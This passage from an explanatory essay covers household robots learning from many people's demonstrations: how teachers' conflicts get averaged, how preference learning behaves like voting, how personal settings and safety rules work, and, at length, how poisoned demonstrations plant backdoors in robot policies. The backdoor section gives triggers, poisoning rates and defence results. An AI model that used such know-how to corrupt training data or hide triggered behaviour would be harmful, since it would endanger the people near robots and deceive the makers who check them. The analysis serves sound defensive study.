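Experiments have produced similar failures. *ABC* (2022), a paper on imitation from mixed demonstrations, gave a simulated agent 1,000 routes to one corner of a square and a similar set to another corner to learn from. When trained on both sets together by plain behavioural cloning, the agent earned no meaningful reward. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated course with four usable passages to test a policy that gives one answer per situation. The policy sometimes reached the goal by settling on one passage, but it often got stuck near an obstacle.

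Policies that represent several options can avoid the middle. Flow matching, a common method, trains a network to shift a random list of numbers in small steps until it becomes a movement that a teacher might have made. Different random starts can lead to different movements, so the policy can pass on either side. When Jia and colleagues ran such a policy 100 times on their course, it used the four passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times.

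The robot also has to stick to its choice. If it picks a side again every half second, it may still weave towards the vase. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) introduced an early policy of this type and found that some rival methods kept switching between options when pushing two blocks into two bins. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reported a driving policy that could produce both left and right turns but could behave inconsistently in complex city driving without a set route.

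It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared the two approaches on 28 standard benchmarks and found that single-answer policies with the same network design did about as well on most. In one benchmark, the robot could push a T-shaped block around either side. Every movement sampled from the flow policy at the point of symmetry went to the same side, and replacing the policy's choice with the average of 64 samples lowered the success rate only from 97% to 95%.

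Pan and colleagues suggest that robots sense so much detail that two recordings rarely show the same situation with different movements. The policy learns to switch abruptly between movements as the view changes. This is reassuring about the vase, but it means a slight difference in the light or the starting position could determine which teacher the robot follows. Conflicts may also be more common in a shared model, where thousands of households might record much the same job. Pan and colleagues leave the case of many tasks for future research.

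A policy that never hits the vase must still follow one teacher or another. Jia and colleagues also gave a real robot 100 demonstrations of picking up a carrot and 100 of picking up a daikon, a long white radish, and counted either vegetable as a success. That is a sensible test of whether a policy can keep two methods apart, but a cook who wanted the carrot would count every daikon as a failure.

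### Scores that turn out to be votes

A company can also pool opinions. It shows people two videos of a robot doing a job, asks which they prefer, and trains a program to give each behaviour a score that predicts their answers. Chatbot developers use the same method, called preference learning. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers option *a* to option *b* is

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

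where *u*(*a*) is the score of *a* and *e* is about 2.718. Equal scores predict a 50/50 split, and a lead of one point predicts that 73% of answers will favour the higher option. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the answers as well as possible.

The formula gives each option one score for everybody. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the answers depend on "hidden context", anything that affects them but is missing from the data, such as who answered. They proved that the scores then rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. The proof assumes that there are unlimited answers and that each pair of options is equally likely to be asked about.

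Suppose five people compare three places to keep the knives. Three rank the drawer first, the block second and a magnetic strip third. The other two rank the block first, the strip second and the drawer third.

| Place | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda total | Wins a majority against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 6 | 0 | 6 | Block and strip |
| Block | 3 | 4 | 7 | Strip |
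| Strip | 0 | 2 | 2 | Neither |

The drawer beats each rival by three votes to two, but the block wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, so the robot learns to use the block. The formula's scores, fitted to these answers, predict that about 58% of people will prefer the block to the drawer, but only 40% do.

The block is a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank the drawer last. But the company never chose to use a Borda count and may think it has only measured what people like.

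Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college applications and learns mostly from well-off users. These users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot therefore mentions the grants less, and poorer students lose information they badly need. A household robot could similarly learn to put plates on a high shelf because most people like them there, even though a few people can't reach it.

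More data wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone cannot always show which option has the highest average benefit, because each answer records which option a person prefers but not how strongly. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme views.

They partly remedy this by fitting a range of scores to each option, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tried it on chatbot responses that people had judged either for helpfulness or for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The method detected the conflict without being told which judgements were which. A robot company could use a similar method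 to find lessons that it shouldn't average, although comparisons of robot movements may be noisier than comparisons of text.

### What voting theory rules out

A better voting rule would help only up to a point. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one group ranking can meet three modest demands at once: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should agree; the group's order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two; and no one person should always get their way.

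Borda count fails the demand about pairs. The block wins when the magnetic strip is on the list, but if the company drops the strip, which was nobody's first choice, the drawer beats the block by three votes to two.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result in the 1970s about rules that pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, either one person always decides or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In the knife example, if two of the people who prefer the drawer falsely rank the block last, the block drops to 5 points and the drawer wins with 6.

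Teachers can use the same tactic in demonstrations. Suppose five owners teach a robot how far to keep a blade from people. Four demonstrate 0.5 m, and the fifth wants 0.6 m. If she demonstrates 0.6 m honestly, the average is 0.52 m, but she can raise it to 0.6 m by demonstrating 1 m. She has then made her recordings less truthful to get her way, although she isn't an attacker and some people would call her conscientious.

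Groups can still choose sensibly despite these theorems. A majority vote between two options avoids both problems. For choices along a single scale, such as a thermostat setting, the group can take the median of each person's favourite value. Nobody gains by exaggerating if each person likes other values less the further they are from their favourite. In the blade example, the median stays at 0.5 m even if one owner demonstrates 5 m.

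A group can also settle a disagreement by drawing one person's name and following that person's first choice, which gives nobody a reason to lie about their preference. A policy that reproduces its teachers' options in proportion to their recordings is close to such a lottery. This is fine for passing a vase, but few people would accept a robot that puts the knives in the drawer on most days and in the block on the others. The chances would also depend on the number of recordings rather than the number of people, so a company that supplied 10,000 recordings would have the same chance of getting its choice as 200 owners combined who supplied 50 each.

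For questions of taste, it is often best to let people choose separately. The theorems apply when everyone has to live with one answer, but two households don't need to keep their knives in the same place.

### Personal settings over a shared model

A maker can instead use a fixed default, which is cheap and predictable. Robots can also follow settings for each household, and direct evidence shows that this helps. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that asks its user for a few examples, such as "yellow shirts go in the drawer" and "black shirts go in the closet". A language model summarises these examples as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, and applies it to new objects.

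Wu and colleagues tested the language model on 96 written scenarios. Using common sense alone, it chose the right place for 45.6% of the objects. With one person's examples, it was right for 91.2% of objects not in the examples. The scenarios deliberately included many different ways of sorting, so a common-sense default might do better in a typical home. A real robot, run three times in each of eight scenarios, put away 85% of the objects correctly.

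Like other written lessons, the rule is easy for an owner to read and correct without recording anything. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when people wrote the summaries themselves, which suggests that an owner's corrections would help.

Personalising how a robot moves is harder. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested VLAs in simulation on 312 tasks, using 37 preferences such as keeping away from part of a table or turning a mug's handle outward. The models struggled to follow preferences given only in words but could learn them from demonstrations.

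The models kept their ordinary skills better when trained on a mixture of recordings with and without preferences than when trained on one kind after the other. But mixing could also weaken what they learned about motion preferences, which would include keeping a blade away from someone's body. Li and colleagues also found that the models still had difficulty when two preferences conflicted or when a preference conflicted with the task.

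A default can be hard to override even when the user gives a clear instruction. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presented 8,707 household scenes to 10 models that roboticists use. In each scene, the possible actions served different values. In one, the robot can either mop up water on the hallway floor or comfort a woman who is crouching against the wall, crying. When left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy.

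Han and colleagues then told each model which value to put first. When that value matched the model's default, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When it conflicted, accuracy fell to between 13.4% and 24.6%, compared with about 20% for random guessing. Further training helped, raising one model's accuracy on the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. The scenes were synthetic. Most of the models were also small by current standards, and larger ones may follow instructions better. Still, a maker that promises personal settings should test whether they work when they go against the default.

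Regional or cultural versions are a compromise between a single default and a setting for every home. They make sense for brooms, cookers and cutlery that differ between countries. They are a poor guide to what a particular family wants, and a family that has moved abroad may have a robot with the wrong version. The scenes in *RobotValues* draw on survey respondents from 64 countries, but language models wrote the scenes, so they can't show what people in those countries would choose. A regional version works best as a starting point that each household can change.

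The robot can also ask where an object should go. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a system that learns one user's placements, consults a language model when it is unsure, and can decline to put an object anywhere. Declining is useful with knives, because a knife left in plain view on the counter may be safer than one in an unexpected drawer. When the robot does ask, it should also ask why. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four considerations behind people's arrangements: practical use of space, habit, keeping related things together, and common sense about what belongs where. The robot can suggest an alternative to the knife block if the owner uses it out of habit, but not if she uses it because her child can reach the drawer.

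A robot that asks about every spoon would take up people's time and soon annoy its owner, so it can guess in cases like that. It makes sense for the robot to ask when people are known to disagree and a wrong guess would cause serious problems or be hard to reverse.

### Two people in the same kitchen

Personal settings work less well inside a home, where several people share one drawer. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) say in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* that most earlier work adapts a robot to a single user, and that robots that decide between users' competing preferences remain largely unexplored.

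Some systems that handle several people still serve only one of them. *COMMET* (2025) deals with interruptions to a home robot's work, including another person trying to give it a command. It prompts a language model with five earlier cases to predict how the user would want to resolve the new one. This is reasonable if the other person is a visitor, but if she is the user's wife, the system favors his preferences without considering her reasons.

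Civit and colleagues take the reasons into account. Each possible decision starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and arguments from the users or from the robot's observations support or attack it. The program adds up the strengths of the supporting arguments and subtracts those of the attacking ones to get a total, *E*. For a decision with base score *b*, the final strength is

$$b+(1-b)\frac{E^2}{1+E^2}\ \text{ if } E>0,\qquad b-b\,\frac{E^2}{1+E^2}\ \text{ if } E\le 0$$

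In one household, the owner wants the knife drawer left open, but the care worker wants it locked because the owner's father has dementia. Both decisions start with a base score of 0.5. The argument that he likes to cook for himself has a strength of 0.4 and supports an open drawer. The argument that he seemed confused this morning has a strength of 0.8 and supports a lock. Each argument also attacks the opposite decision. For the open drawer, *E* is −0.4, which gives a final strength of 0.43. The lock gets 0.57, so the robot locks the drawer. If the owner then joins her father in the kitchen and the strength of the argument about his confusion falls to 0.1, the open drawer wins by 0.54 to 0.46.

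Settling teachers' disagreements by argument has three advantages over averaging. The result is always one of the options somebody proposed, and the robot can report which argument decided it. The robot can also change its decision as circumstances change, without retraining.

But someone has to choose the starting scores, and that choice can change the outcome. If the care worker's argument had started at 0.3, the drawer would have stayed open all morning. Civit and colleagues varied the starting scores in an example where a caregiver and a patient disagree during a frailty test, and showed how users' input and the robot's observations could shape the outcome. The example illustrates the method but doesn't establish that families would accept its decisions. Whoever sets the scores has much of the power over those decisions, and in a home that is likely to be the person who set up the robot.

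For small disagreements, a household may do better with simple rules than with a calculation. The person using the kitchen could decide how it is laid out that day, or the robot could leave things where it found them until two people agree. Such rules won't always give the best answer, but everyone can understand them, and people who live together have other chances to settle the matter.

### Should anyone vote on safety?

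Settings and compromises suit matters of taste because a wrong answer does little harm. There are good reasons to treat safety rules differently.

A vote includes only the people who take part. A baby, a visitor or a man with dementia may be exposed to a blade without having any say in how the robot carries it. If 90% of owners accepted a greater risk in return for a tidier kitchen, they would be accepting it partly on behalf of other people.

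Compromise can also be dangerous. Suppose half the teachers stop the robot's arm when a child comes near and half let it continue at 0.4 m a second. An averaged policy would keep the arm moving towards the child at 0.2 m a second. A policy that represents both options would sometimes stop the arm and sometimes let it continue at 0.4 m a second. Neither policy protects the child as the cautious teachers intended.

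Some of the questions are also factual and should be answered by measurement. People may prefer a faster robot, but their preferences don't change how hard a blade must press to cut skin or how long an arm takes to stop.

Testing alone can't settle which rules a robot should follow. A ban on handling knives whenever a person is in the room would protect children, but it would also make the robot useless to someone with severe arthritis who needs help while she cooks. Tests can estimate how often each rule would lead to an injury, but someone still has to decide how much risk is worth taking for how much help. Experts who set a limit are making that judgement, even if they present it as a technical matter.

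Makers already make such judgements, sometimes without saying so. The models that Han and colleagues tested tended to favour safety over privacy in household robots, though nobody had voted on that priority. Many families might agree with it, but someone who wants the robot to stay out of the bathroom even when it hears a noise might not.

Both sides of this argument can be right, because deciding what a rule should say is different from deciding who gets to write it. Voters don't choose how thick the insulation on electrical wiring must be, for example, but they elect the governments that appoint someone to set the standard, and they can complain if it's set badly. Robot safety rules could work in a similar way. A named body would publish each rule with its evidence and reasons, hear from people near the robots as well as those who buy them, and reconsider the rule when injuries or complaints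 suggest it is wrong.

Households could then choose freely within the rules. They could usually add restrictions, such as banning the robot from touching knives, but a restriction can harm someone in the home who depends on the help it removes. The father whose drawer is locked all day may be safer from cuts and still have good reason to object, and the rules should let him appeal to someone other than the person who locked it.

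## How poisoned demonstrations corrupt a shared model

An owner who exaggerates how far a blade should stay from people still wants a safe robot. Other bad lessons come from people who are careless or want the robot to fail. If a company pools their recordings with everyone else's, the damage can reach the whole fleet.

A careless lesson contains a fault the teacher didn't mean to teach. The knife owner gives one when she swings the blade past her hip, and so does a contractor who films himself leaving drawers half open. Someone who knows what to look for can see such faults in the recordings.

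In data poisoning, someone deliberately puts harmful examples into the training data to change what the trained policy does. The attacker may only want to make the policy worse, so that robots everywhere miss the drawer or drop plates. The maker will probably notice, because the success rate in ordinary tests falls, and can then return to the earlier weights.

A backdoor is much harder to notice, because the hidden behaviour appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a word in the instruction, an object on the table or even the arm's starting position. The robot puts the knives away as usual unless the trigger is present, in which case it may freeze, open its gripper or start a different job.

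### Why a backdoored policy looks normal

In the vase example, teachers disagreed about what to do in the same situation, so a simple policy had to compromise. A backdoor creates no such conflict. Let *C* stand for the clean moments in the training data and *P* for the poisoned ones. Behavioural cloning then minimises

$$\sum_{i\in C}\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i)-a_i\rVert^{2}+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert \pi_\theta(o_j)-b_j\rVert^{2}$$

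where *o* is what the robot sensed, *a* is an honest teacher's movement and *b* is the movement the attacker wants. The trigger is present in every poisoned moment and in none of the clean ones. A large enough policy can therefore make both sums small at once, and it gives up little or nothing on ordinary jobs by learning the attacker's job too.

This also explains how a small share of the data can have a large effect. Suppose 1% of the recordings show a blade 0.2 m from a person and the rest keep it at 0.5 m. If the two groups can't be told apart from the images, a policy trained on squared error keeps the blade at 0.497 m, so the bad recordings have little effect. But if every bad recording contains a trigger that the other recordings lack, the policy can learn to move the blade to 0.2 m whenever the trigger is present, because the bad recordings are its only examples of what to do then.

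Running the policy a thousand times without the trigger checks only the first sum, and more such runs won't help. The formula doesn't give the number of examples a real network needs to learn the connection, so that has to be measured in experiments.

### A real arm and three bad episodes

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested how few poisoned episodes are enough to corrupt a model. They used SmolVLA, the small model first trained on public community recordings, and an SO-101, a cheap arm popular with hobbyists. The robot had to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random spot and place it on a black square. An operator who knew the equipment recorded 400 episodes of 15 seconds each. They used 320 for training and 80 to check the results.

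They trained three versions of the same starting model: one on the 320 clean episodes alone, one with a single poisoned episode added, and one with three. The poisoned episodes linked an odd word in the instruction to a fixed arm position unrelated to the brick. They then tested each version in 120 trials on the real arm, 30 with ordinary instructions and 90 with the trigger word at the beginning, middle or end. In each trial, the arm had 30 seconds to get the brick onto the square.

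| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success with ordinary instructions | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

Three episodes, or 45 seconds of recording, were enough to disable the robot on command. In the poisoned episodes, the trigger word appeared only at the start of the instruction, but it worked just as well in the middle or at the end. Bühler and Schutera also compared each model's predicted movements with the operator's on the 80 unused recordings, scoring them from 0 (the worst result in the experiment) to 1 (the best). With ordinary instructions, the score was about 0.94. For the model with three poisoned episodes, the trigger word lowered it to 0.17, which fits an arm that has learned to go to the attacker's position and stay there.

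The trigger word alone cut the clean model's success rate from 50% to 27.8%, presumably because the model handles instructions with a strange word in them less well. The effect of a single poisoned episode should therefore be judged by comparing 27.8% with 6.7%, or 25 successes with 6 in 90 trials. That is still a large drop, but the model with one poisoned episode had not learned the attacker's position, since its movement score stayed at 0.94. Each row of the table also rests on one trained model, so some of the gap between 25 and 6 could come from chance differences between training runs.

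The claim that ordinary performance was unharmed also needs some caution. With 30 trials and a success rate near 50%, the policy could have become several percentage points worse undetected. Bühler and Schutera acknowledge that the experiment covered only one task, one model, one arm, one trigger word and one hidden behaviour. It shows convincingly that the attack can work on real hardware with very little data, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

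### What the attacker has to control

A householder who uploads recordings controls some of the data. A contractor hired to train a company's model controls the training process, including the formula. Someone who publishes a ready-made skill package controls the finished model. These levels of control call for different safeguards, so it matters which one an experiment gives the attacker.

The simplest attack on data alone comes from a simulated car race rather than a robot. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, altered 2.31% of the recorded moments so that a small patch in the picture made the trained policy accelerate almost every time. The policy's score without the patch stayed close to that of a clean policy. All the recorded driving was correct, so a reviewer who checked only the driver's actions would have found no fault.

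Kalra and colleagues also found that timing matters a lot. Showing the patch at 100 random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, but showing it at well-chosen moments lowered it to about −4,700. Timing is likely to matter for a robot holding a knife too, since opening the gripper above the drawer does no harm but opening it above someone's foot injures them.

Several studies have poisoned the training data of vision-language-action models. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, poisoned 10% of the demonstrations for LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The trigger was a box with a toxic warning label. When the box was on the table, the robot was supposed to ignore its instructions and move it to one side. The model π0 did this in 97.0% of trials and OpenVLA in 58.4%.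 Success on ordinary tasks hardly fell in any task group and rose slightly in most.

Corrupting a single movement takes fewer poisoned demonstrations than corrupting a whole task. In *DropVLA* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues made OpenVLA open its gripper when a coloured mark came into view. They poisoned 0.31% of the episodes, or about one of the 432. In simulation, the gripper opened within a twentieth of a second in 98.67% to 99.83% of trials, and the model kept at least 98.5% of its ordinary success rate. A robot with this backdoor could carry knives safely for months and then drop one when the mark appeared.

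The attacker in *State Backdoor* (2026), by Guo, Jiang and colleagues, needs to poison 10% of the data and later set the arm's starting position, as a maintenance technician might be able to do. On a real SO-101 arm, with five models and five tasks, the robot failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials that began from the position chosen as the trigger. Without the trigger, success fell by less than four percentage points. But the main comparison doesn't include how often an unpoisoned model fails from the same position, a check that changed how the Lego experiment's result should be interpreted.

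Guo and colleagues suggest that a data owner could use the same trick legitimately, by planting a harmless hidden response in its recordings and later testing whether a company had trained on them without permission. In their tests, this check identified the planted starting position on the first attempt about 97% of the time. It could help contributors who have no other way to learn whose robots were trained on their recordings. For a third-party reviewer, though, the planted response would still be an undeclared hidden behaviour.

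*BadVLA* (2025) assumes an attacker who controls training, such as an outside firm that trains models for a fee. In simulation, its triggers, which included a red mug, made the robot fail in nearly every trial, while its success rate without them stayed above 93%. A cruder attack on the data alone didn't work because the resulting model could no longer do any of its tasks, with or without the trigger. Later data-only attacks did work, which shows that this failure was due to the crude method rather than any resistance to poisoned data in VLAs.

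Two further studies tried to make the robot carry out a whole task chosen by the attacker. In *AttackVLA* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues poisoned 4% of the data and used a phrase and an object together as the trigger. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues poisoned only 1%, but they assumed an attacker who also runs the training.

An attacker who controls the finished model doesn't need to alter the training data. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier attack, TrojanRobot, that adds a hidden component to the model. Someone who writes a skill package could do the same.

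Every backdoor also requires the trigger to turn up when the robot is in use, as the next table sets out.

| Attack | Needed before release | Needed when the robot is in use | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues | Some data | A patch in the camera image | Simulated car race |
| Zhou and colleagues | Some data | An object in view | Simulation |
| Xu and colleagues | Some data | A mark or object in view | Simulation and a real arm |
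| Bühler and Schutera | Some data | A word in the instruction | Real arm |
| Guo and colleagues | Some data | The arm's starting position | Simulation and a real arm |
| Li and colleagues | Some data | A phrase and an object | Simulation and a real arm |
| Huang and colleagues | Some data and the training process | An object in view | Simulation and a real arm |
| *BadVLA* | The training process | A patch or object in view | Simulation |

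### Making a robot fail is easier than making it obey

Studies use "attack success" to mean two very different outcomes. In some studies, the attack succeeds if the robot fails at its own job. In others, the robot has to complete the attacker's whole job by reaching for the right object, gripping it, carrying it and putting it down.

Huang and colleagues repeated the attack by Zhou and colleagues on a later version of OpenVLA, with only 1% of the data poisoned. In one group of tasks, the trigger kept the robot from completing the instructed job in 94.2% of trials, but the robot completed the attacker's job in only 35.6%. It usually reached for the trigger object and then failed while lifting, releasing or placing it.

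Across all the models and tasks tested, the paper's method completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of trials at this level of poisoning, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method. The gain depends on the attacker running the training, so a dishonest training contractor could use the method but a stranger who uploads recordings couldn't.

Attacks that rely on the camera also tend to work better in simulation than on real robots. When Guo and colleagues tried the *BadVLA* method on their real arm, the robot failed in 54% to 76% of trials, well below the figures from simulation. They blame changes in lighting, viewpoint and background. Li and colleagues found that an early version of the gripper attack by Xu and colleagues succeeded in more than 90% of simulated trials on average but in only 20% on a real Franka arm, a common research robot. Xu and colleagues later ran their own tests with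 a Franka arm and described the attack's effect as "non-trivial".

Attacks that make a robot carry out a whole task chosen by the attacker have worked on real arms about half the time. Li and colleagues used a robot that could put a piece of fried chicken either on a plate or in a rubbish bin. Their trigger produced the attacker's choice in 50% of trials, compared with 58.4% in simulation, and the robot succeeded at its ordinary task 60% of the time. Huang and colleagues gave a real arm 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. With a blue cup in the scene as the trigger, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its assigned task in 72. The same policy also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger, so the backdoor did not cause all 72 failures.

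An attack that works half the time is unreliable for an attacker who needs one particular robot to act at one particular moment, but it should still worry a maker with 10,000 robots. The triggers that worked best on real hardware were a word and a starting position, neither of which depends on how the kitchen looks to a camera.

The studies disagree about whether words or objects make better triggers. Xu and colleagues poisoned very little of the data and found that word triggers worked inconsistently, while visual marks worked almost perfectly. Li and colleagues poisoned more of the data and wanted the robot to carry out a whole task. Their attack succeeded 66.7% of the time with a phrase, 46.2% with an object and 58.4% with both. The studies also used different models and hidden behaviours, so it is hard to say which difference explains the results. A reviewer who screens only the images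 or only the instructions would miss attacks that work.

### Defences that researchers have tried

Most of the defences in these studies come from work on image recognition or chatbots. Some clean up what the robot sees or hears while it works, some alter the model after training, and one acts during training. The results in the table come from simulation, except those of Guo and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack | Success of the attack without it | With it |
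|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the camera images | *BadVLA* | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Compress the camera images | Huang and colleagues | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| Add noise to the images | *BadVLA* | 98.8% | 94.1% |
| Add noise to the images | Li and colleagues | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| Steer the model's attention to relevant parts of the image | Guo and colleagues | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Train further on clean demonstrations | Huang and colleagues | 86.4% | 73.4% |
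| Have a language model look for suspicious instructions | Li and colleagues | 75.4% | 54.7% |
| Add a protective sentence to every instruction | Li and colleagues | 75.4% | 0% |

The protective sentence stopped every attack, but it also reduced ordinary success to zero, which made the robot useless. The language model that screened instructions did better than most, but it still let through more than half of the attacks and could not stop those triggered by an object on the table.

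Image defences fail against the starting-position trigger because the signal isn't in the image. When Guo and colleagues halved the image quality, the attack still worked 86% of the time, and the robot got noticeably worse at its real job. They also removed up to 10% of the network's units to try to cut out the backdoor, but the attack's success rate stayed above 90%.

Further training on clean data is the most natural remedy, because makers do it anyway with each update, but it helped only a little. After 5,000 extra training steps, the attack by Huang and colleagues still worked in 73.4% of trials. The robot's success rate in ordinary trials had also dropped from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the apparent improvement may only reflect a less capable robot. In *BadVLA*, models later trained on new groups of tasks still failed when the trigger appeared in 91% to 98% of trials on average. If a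 household installs a backdoored model and adds 50 clean lessons of its own, those lessons are unlikely to remove the backdoor.

These tests are biased, because the people who ran them had also designed the attack and had reason to show that it survives. A defence built for robots might do better. Most of the defences in the table also act too late, after the poisoned recordings have shaped the weights. Only the one that steers the model's attention is meant to stop a backdoor from forming during training, and it made almost no difference to the starting-position trigger. To retrain without the poisoned episodes, a company would first have to find them, and Bühler and Schutera say it is an open question how few an auditor could still detect in a large collection.

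### Does a bigger collection protect the model?

Research on language models gives some reason to doubt that a few bad episodes would get lost among millions of good ones. Bühler and Schutera quote a finding by Souly and colleagues that "250 poison samples can reliably poison models between 600M and 13B parameters". The largest of these models had more than 20 times as many parameters (weights) as the smallest. Larger models usually learn from more text, so if the number of poisoned samples stays the same, the attacker needs a smaller share of that text.

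The number of poisoned episodes an attacker needs in a large collection depends on whether the attack requires a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of episodes. The three poisoned episodes in the experiment made up 1% of the data. The community collection behind SmolVLA has about 22,900 episodes, and Bühler and Schutera calculate that 1% of it would be roughly 230. If the number is constant, three would be enough. In a company's collection of 10 million episodes, an attacker would need 100,000 episodes under the first assumption and three under the second. The knife owner's 50 recordings would be more than enough if the number is constant, but far too few if the attack requires 1% of the data.

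The formula offers some support for a constant number of poisoned recordings, because they remain the only ones that contain the trigger however many clean ones the company adds. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the attack's success rate also didn't rise in proportion to the share of poisoned data. On OpenVLA, the attack worked in 61.1% of trials with 2% of the data poisoned, 75.4% with 4% and 75.7% with 10%.

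The inference from text to robots may also fail. A robot has to get a long series of movements right, and the attacks at 1% often broke down halfway. Cameras, arms and rooms vary, so a mark that looks distinctive in one laboratory may look different through a robot's camera in somebody's kitchen. Li and colleagues also found that longer training first strengthened their backdoor and then began to weaken it, probably because the model came to rely more on the clean data. In a much larger collection, a handful of poisoned episodes might never have much influence.

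None of these robot studies reports a test that keeps the number of poisoned episodes fixed while making the clean collection 10 or 100 times larger, which would show directly whether adding clean data weakens the attack. No one has shown that three episodes can corrupt a model trained on millions. But until someone runs that test, a company has no good reason to treat a contributor as harmless because he supplied less than 1% of the data.

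### Robots that send updates instead of recordings

Many owners would rather not send pictures of their homes to a company. Federated learning avoids this. Each robot trains its own copy of the shared model on the recordings it holds and sends back only the resulting changes to the weights. The company averages these changes and sends out a new model. In the simplest version, with *K* robots, this is

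$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

where *θ* is the old set of weights and *Δ<sub>k</sub>* is the change that robot *k* sends. The recordings never leave the house.

One participant can have an outsized effect because averaging doesn't limit the size of each change. Suppose 999 of 1,000 robots leave a certain weight alone. If the last robot changes it by 0.01, the shared weight moves by only 0.00001. If that robot instead reports a change of 10, the shared weight moves by 0.01, as much as if all 1,000 robots had changed it by 0.01. The owner who demonstrated 1 m to pull the blade distance up to 0.6 m used the same weakness, but the size of the kitchen limits a demonstration, while an update can contain a number of any size.

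A company can refuse updates above a certain size or replace the plain average with one that is less sensitive to extreme values. These defenses limit crudely exaggerated updates but may not stop a backdoor. Honest robots never meet the trigger, so their updates do little to correct how the model behaves when the trigger appears. An attacker may also register many robots, or pretend to, and send a modest change from each.

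Updates are also harder to review than recordings because, like the model's weights, they are numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at them. Some federated systems encrypt the updates so that the company sees only their total, which gives households more privacy but makes a bad contribution very hard to trace. None of the robot experiments in this section used federated learning, so the risk to robot fleets is inferred from how updates are combined, and its size is unknown.

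### Poisoned written instructions

An attacker can mislead a robot without retraining it if the robot looks up written entries. If someone changes "handles towards the front" to "blades towards the front", the next robot to consult the entry may follow the altered instruction. A person can easily spot that change, but it is harder to spot text that looks like background information but that the robot's language model treats as a command.

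The evidence here comes from software. Bühler and Schutera mention MCPTox, a study that found high success rates for attacks on real servers that supply tools to language-model agents. Malicious packages have also already appeared in registries of skills for such agents.

### Cases outside the laboratory

All the attacks on robot policies in this section were experiments researchers ran on their own models. None of the studies reports an outsider poisoning a robot in use. The nearest example Bühler and Schutera give is xAI's chatbot Grok, which they say shows how malicious text spread across the internet can undermine a model's training. Their source is a social media post.

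A sceptic could say that we should expect few real attacks. Most of these attacks need someone to bring a trigger, such as a marked box, to the robot, and a person who can do that can do harm in simpler ways. Robots that learn from strangers' recordings are also still uncommon in homes, so attackers have had few targets.

The sceptic's argument is fairly good for a single household and weaker for a fleet. One poisoned model would carry the same backdoor into every home, and a spoken trigger can reach many robots at once through a television or a loudspeaker. If the trigger is an ordinary object such as a red mug, no one has to bring it into the home. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that none has happened, because a backdoored robot works normally in ordinary use, and if it drops a knife once, its owner will probably blame the gripper. To find the real cause, the maker would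 need a record of what the robot saw and heard just before it let go, and a list of the recordings used to train its model.

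## Screening demonstrations and limiting what one contributor can change

Before a company trains its model, each recording is still a separate file that a reviewer can trace, watch and delete. Some bad recordings will get past any reviewer, so it also matters how much a single contributor can change the model.

### Who recorded it, and on which robot

A reviewer can start by checking a demonstration's provenance, a record that should give the teacher, the robot model, the date, and anyone who later edited or labelled the file. Bühler and Schutera, who disabled a robot arm with three poisoned episodes, want open robotics projects to prioritize provenance. They needed no new recordings because they made the poisoned episodes from copies of clean ones. In each copy, they repeated the first camera image for the full 15 seconds, added a trigger word to the instruction, and replaced every movement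 with the same arm position.

A digital signature can expose such a copy. When a recording ends, the robot calculates a hash of the file, a short number that would almost certainly change if the file did, and signs it with a secret key kept in its hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this robot made the file and that nobody has edited it. Someone who makes a legitimate edit, such as blurring a child's face, should sign the new version and keep a link to the old one.

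A valid signature proves where a file came from, not that the lesson is good. If the knife owner swings the blade past her hip, her robot will still sign the recording, and an attacker's robot will sign a deliberately harmful one. Signatures also offer less protection for hobby arms, whose owners control the computer that would hold the key, and for head-camera videos, which no robot records. They may be most useful after a reviewer finds a harmful recording, because they help the reviewer find the same teacher's other work.

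### Whether the pictures, words and movements agree

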